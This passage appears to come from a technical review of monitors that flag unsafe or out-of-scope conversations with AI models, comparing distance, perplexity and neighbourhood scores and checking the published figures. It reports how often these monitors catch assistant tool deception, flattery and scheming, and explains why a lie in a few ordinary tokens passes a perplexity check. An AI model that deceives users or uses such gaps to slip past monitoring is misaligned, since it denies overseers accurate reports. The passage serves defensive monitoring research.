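A few unlikely tokens hardly change the perplexity of a long conversation, as with the doubtful year in the biography example. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 1 nat, giving a perplexity of 2.72. If the assistant lies about a tool in ten of those tokens, at 5 nats each, the perplexity rises only to 3.00. If it instead flatters the user for 100 tokens, at 2.5 nats each, the perplexity rises to 3.96. This matches the results, where perplexity helped detect flattery but not tool deception. The lie may also contain no unlikely tokens, since "your playlist has been created" is what an assistant normally writes after using a tool.

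The distance has a different weakness, which is that it adds little to the guard model's own score for flattering and controlling conversations. When Feng and colleagues plotted the vectors of a Qwen guard model in two dimensions, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and the flattering and controlling ones lay near the same line. Their position along it already determines the guard's score, and they are not unusual in any other direction.

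Insecure code and tool deception lay further from the line, and Feng and colleagues report that the distance alarm helped most with these failures. This is true only of relative gains. For the plotted model, the share of insecure code caught rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative improvement, while the share of jailbreaks caught rose by 22 percentage points. Distance from the line therefore doesn't predict very well how many more failures an operator would catch.

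### A return to classification

These tests compute the distance from the representations of a guard model trained on safe and unsafe labels. When Feng and colleagues instead used the pretrained Gemma model, before any such training, the combined monitor caught between 39.3% and 40.0% on average, barely more than the guard's 38.8%. Averaging the guard model's vectors over all tokens also gave only 39.3%. Most of the gain appeared only with the guard's vector for the last token, which is the input to its classification layer and which training therefore shapes most directly.

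Similarly, training RoBERTa on topic labels made neighbouring news topics much easier to separate by distance. Part of the separation comes from the labels, even though the distance formula doesn't use them. Perplexity comes from another model, fine-tuned on conversations already marked safe. Neither score uses the confidence of the assistant that wrote the replies, so these results don't show whether preference tuning damages that confidence.

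Training on more labelled failures helped more than adding the OOD scores. When Feng and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter guard on six of the seven failure types as well as the original data, it caught an average of 51.8% of the seventh, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both OOD scores. Some of this improvement comes from similarity between the test sets, two of which involve deception about tools. The benefit also varied widely by failure type. The share of scheming caught rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but the share of insecure code caught reached only 1.9%.

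The experiment also included a general instruction-tuned model, which was given written rules and output its certainty that a conversation complied with them. This stated uncertainty alone caught only 10.3% on average, but adding it to the guard raised the guard's average from 38.8% to 41.2%. Adding the distance raised the average more but caused far more false alarms on unfamiliar text.

### False alarms on harmless conversations

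A false-alarm rate of 1% holds only for conversations like those used to set the threshold. The harmless Swahili conversations described earlier were different, and the guard with distance flagged 98.4% of them. The guard with both perplexity and distance flagged 97.8%, while the guard with stated uncertainty flagged only 1.1%.

It may seem surprising that adding just 20 such conversations to a reference set of thousands cut the rate for the distance to 7.6%, but the covariance explains it. Suppose $m$ new examples sit close together at a squared distance $d^2$ from the mean of $n$ old ones. They stretch the covariance in their own direction, and the squared distance of another conversation at the same place becomes approximately

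$$d_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{d^2}{1 + \frac{m}{n} d^2}$$

With 20,000 old examples and a squared distance of 5,000, adding 20 new ones reduces that distance to 5,000/6 = 833.

The stretching makes everything in that direction look more familiar, including harmful conversations in Swahili. The average catch rate stayed at 44.8% after the repair, but none of the seven failure sets is in Swahili, so the benchmark can't show whether the monitor would still catch a harmful reply in that language. If it wouldn't, the guard model would have to catch the reply alone. An operator who extends the reference set in this way should also test with harmful examples of the new kind.

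The 7.6% rate is still more than seven times the intended rate. Swahili is also an easy case, because a reviewer can immediately see what the false alarms have in common. Harmless requests that are unusual in many different ways would need many separate additions.

### Modelling safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use no unsafe labels in *Trust The Typical*. They collect about 40,000 ordinary prompts and treat any large departure from them as a possible threat. Three separate text encoders turn each prompt into vectors, so the method doesn't use the assistant's internal states either.

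The method uses neighbourhoods instead of one Gaussian. Each reference text has a ball around it that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The first two measurements are whether a new text falls inside any of these balls and how many it falls inside. The new text also has a ball around it, which reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the *other texts being tested*. The other two measurements are whether any reference texts fall inside that ball and how many do. Each of three encoders produces these four measurements, giving twelve numbers per text. A standard novelty detector, fitted only on the safe examples, turns them into a score.

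| Harmful test set | Mahalanobis | Neighbourhood method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 72.6 | 99.4 |
| Civil Comments | 62.3 | 96.8 |
| AdvBench | 27.2 | 95.8 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 22.4 | 75.9 |
| XSTest | 22.9 | 58.0 |

*AUROC in percent against ordinary safe prompts, from Ganguly and colleagues. The first two sets contain toxic or offensive text, the others mostly harmful requests. The right-hand column uses a one-class support vector machine as the novelty detector.*

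The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on the harmful requests, possibly because they are short and plainly worded, which puts them closer to the middle of a very varied reference set than many safe prompts are. The neighbourhood method did far better, but its results on the last two sets were too poor for an alarm.

The advantage may be smaller in practice. The second pair of measurements depends on which other texts are in the test batch, and a batch of harmful prompts from one benchmark is very different from a bank's normal traffic. Ganguly and colleagues tested the first pair alone, which needs only the new text and the reference set. The error rate they report rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% on four benchmarks.

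Two of the paper's reported values for that error rate do not fit its definition, the share of *safe* prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. The paper reports 22.17% for an OR-Bench test with 1,500 harmless prompts that sound sensitive and 600 toxic ones. That percentage matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives it. In another test, the reported 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts and cannot be a share of the 250 safe ones.

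The published figures therefore appear to give the share of harmful prompts that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones, rather than the false-alarm rate. On that reading, the method missed 2.0% of OffensEval and 17.3% of AdvBench, with false alarms fixed at 5%. The OR-Bench result would then be weak evidence about over-refusal, which the paper uses it to measure. The reference set for that test also came from OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, so it already included similar sensitive-sounding prompts.

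Most of the tests also take their safe and harmful texts from different collections. The safe texts are mainly instructions written for assistants, while the harmful ones include tweets and website comments, so a detector could separate them by format without recognising harm. When Ganguly and colleagues used preferred and rejected replies from a single collection, no method did significantly better than chance. They attribute this to toxic content in the preferred replies, which is probably part of the reason. However, the method reached 93.4% on OR-Bench, which contains both safe and harmful prompts, so it can detect more than format.

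The same doubt applies to the claim that the method works in more than 14 languages. It detected harmful prompts about equally well in all of them, with AUROCs near 98%, but the paper describes no *harmless* test prompts in languages other than English. A detector that flagged all German text would also score well on harmful German prompts. The high score in English suggests that the detector responds to more than language, but given the Swahili result, an operator would need to see results on harmless prompts in the other languages before using the alarm on multilingual requests.

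### Scoring the prompt and the answer together

A prompt can be ambiguous where the answer to it is not. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, therefore scores both at once. The operator first names a category to detect, such as "impossible to answer". Llama 3 then writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that don't, and answers them all. The method joins the vectors of each prompt and answer into one vector $z$, fits a Gaussian to each group, and compares the two:

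$$\Lambda(z) = \log \frac{p_{\text{fits}}(z)}{p_{\text{does not fit}}(z)}$$

A high value means that the conversation probably belongs to the category.

Tint partly answers the earlier objection that a model of familiar text supplies only one of the two likelihoods needed, because it supplies the other by describing the unwanted inputs in advance. But this makes it a two-class classifier trained on synthetic examples. It won't recognise a category that nobody has named, and each new one needs its own examples, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

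400 examples are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix over the joined vectors, which would have more than 8 million entries. The full matrix failed completely in Tint's test. The version that worked keeps only the variance of each dimension and the covariance between matching dimensions of the prompt and the answer.

The first test used 300 ordinary instructions and 560 questions that need tools the model lacks, such as one about the current weather. The AUROC was 99.1%, and the reported false-positive rate was 1.8% at 95% recall. On AdvBench, the figures were 97.9% and 2.1%. The method needed at most the first 20 tokens of each answer, so it could stop a reply early.

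Including the answer probably helps because models often state their limits in stock replies such as "I don't have access to real-time information." Such a reply places the joined vector of prompt and answer close to those of other unanswerable questions. This uniformity helps here, though it makes semantic entropy useless on refusals. Tint's comparison of scoring rules offers some support. On AdvBench, a distance-based rule reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.871 with the prompt alone, and what appears to be the same rule reached 0.922 on the joined vector. The Gaussian version reached 0.934, so adding the answer seems to matter more than using Gaussians.

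The comparisons with other detectors are less trustworthy. For the distance-based rule on AdvBench, the paper reports an AUROC of 82.1% and a false-positive rate of 7.8% at 95% recall. These figures can't both be right, because a detector that catches 95% of its targets at a false-positive rate of 7.8% must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.078) = 87.6%. Two other pairs of baseline figures are impossible for the same reason. Tint's figures are consistent with one another, but the size of its advantage over the baselines is uncertain.

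The unwanted category also changes with the deployment. A model without tools can't answer a question about today's weather, but the question is routine for an assistant that can search the web. An operator who adds a search tool would have to generate the examples again.

### Requests outside an assistant's scope

The most common unwanted request to a bank's assistant is probably a harmless one about something other than banking. Li and colleagues' distance score flagged reworded banking requests more often than unsupported ones. They also compared several scores on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, computing them before the model wrote any answer.

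| Score | Newsgroup posts (far) | Banking requests (near) | Travel requests (near) | Half of Banking77 (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 79.9 | 86.1 | 67.1 |
| Softmax | 79.9 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 46.8 |
| Energy | 70.7 | 88.7 | 92.0 | 41.8 |
| Linear detector trained on both kinds | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 |

*AUROC in percent, by reference set, from Li and colleagues. The energy figures for Banking77 are identical to those for another score in the same comparison, so they may be a copying error.*

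The distance score detected the far shift perfectly but did poorly on Banking77, where supported and unsupported requests are most alike. Softmax and energy scores beat it in the two middle columns, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that distance performed much better on banking requests with an untuned LLaMA. The two studies defined unfamiliar requests differently, so neither ranking will necessarily hold for a new scope.

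The linear detector did best on every near shift, but its training included labelled out-of-scope examples. An operator can write some of these, since a bank knows that people will ask about insurance or the weather, but training a detector on them means training a classifier again.

Li and colleagues also set the detector's threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on false alarms. If the operator sets it on $M$ in-scope requests and aims to reject a share $\varepsilon$ of them, then

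$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{in scope}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With 199 requests and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the limit on the rate is 5.5%. This limit holds only if future in-scope requests come from the same source as the 199. Customers who write in Swahili or use unusual wording break that assumption, so the limit doesn't cover the false alarms that worry operators most.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* needs no out-of-scope examples. It translates the internal vectors of pretrained Gemma 2 models into a large set of mostly inactive features, keeps the ten most active at each layer, and learns which features usually follow which from one layer to the next. Requests with unusual transitions get high scores. In a preliminary version, using pairs of neighbouring layers instead of single layers raised the average AUROC from 84.5% to 91.6%. But near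 shifts were again much harder, and the smaller model's performance dropped sharply on CLINC150. The paper attributes this to features that are too coarse to tell 150 narrow intents apart.

Other tests are closer to an assistant's real work but measure its behaviour instead of an OOD score. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), simulated colleagues ask workplace agents questions that relate to the task but that the agents cannot answer. The agent should admit this, ask for clarification or stop. Distance from the task's usual vocabulary would be a poor alarm for such questions, because they are on topic. Lei and colleagues found that short prompt additions directing the model back to the user's query or its own instructions substantially improved refusals of out-of-scope requests without training.

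These experiments all use benchmark questions, synthetic conversations or simulated users. None tests a distance or perplexity alarm on logged requests to a deployed assistant, where most messages are harmless, many are unusual, and the operator's staff have to read whatever the alarm flags. If 1 message in 1,000 is a real failure, an alarm that catches 45.7% of failures and flags 1% of everything else raises about 22 false alarms for each failure it finds. Harmless messages of an unfamiliar kind could add to that number.
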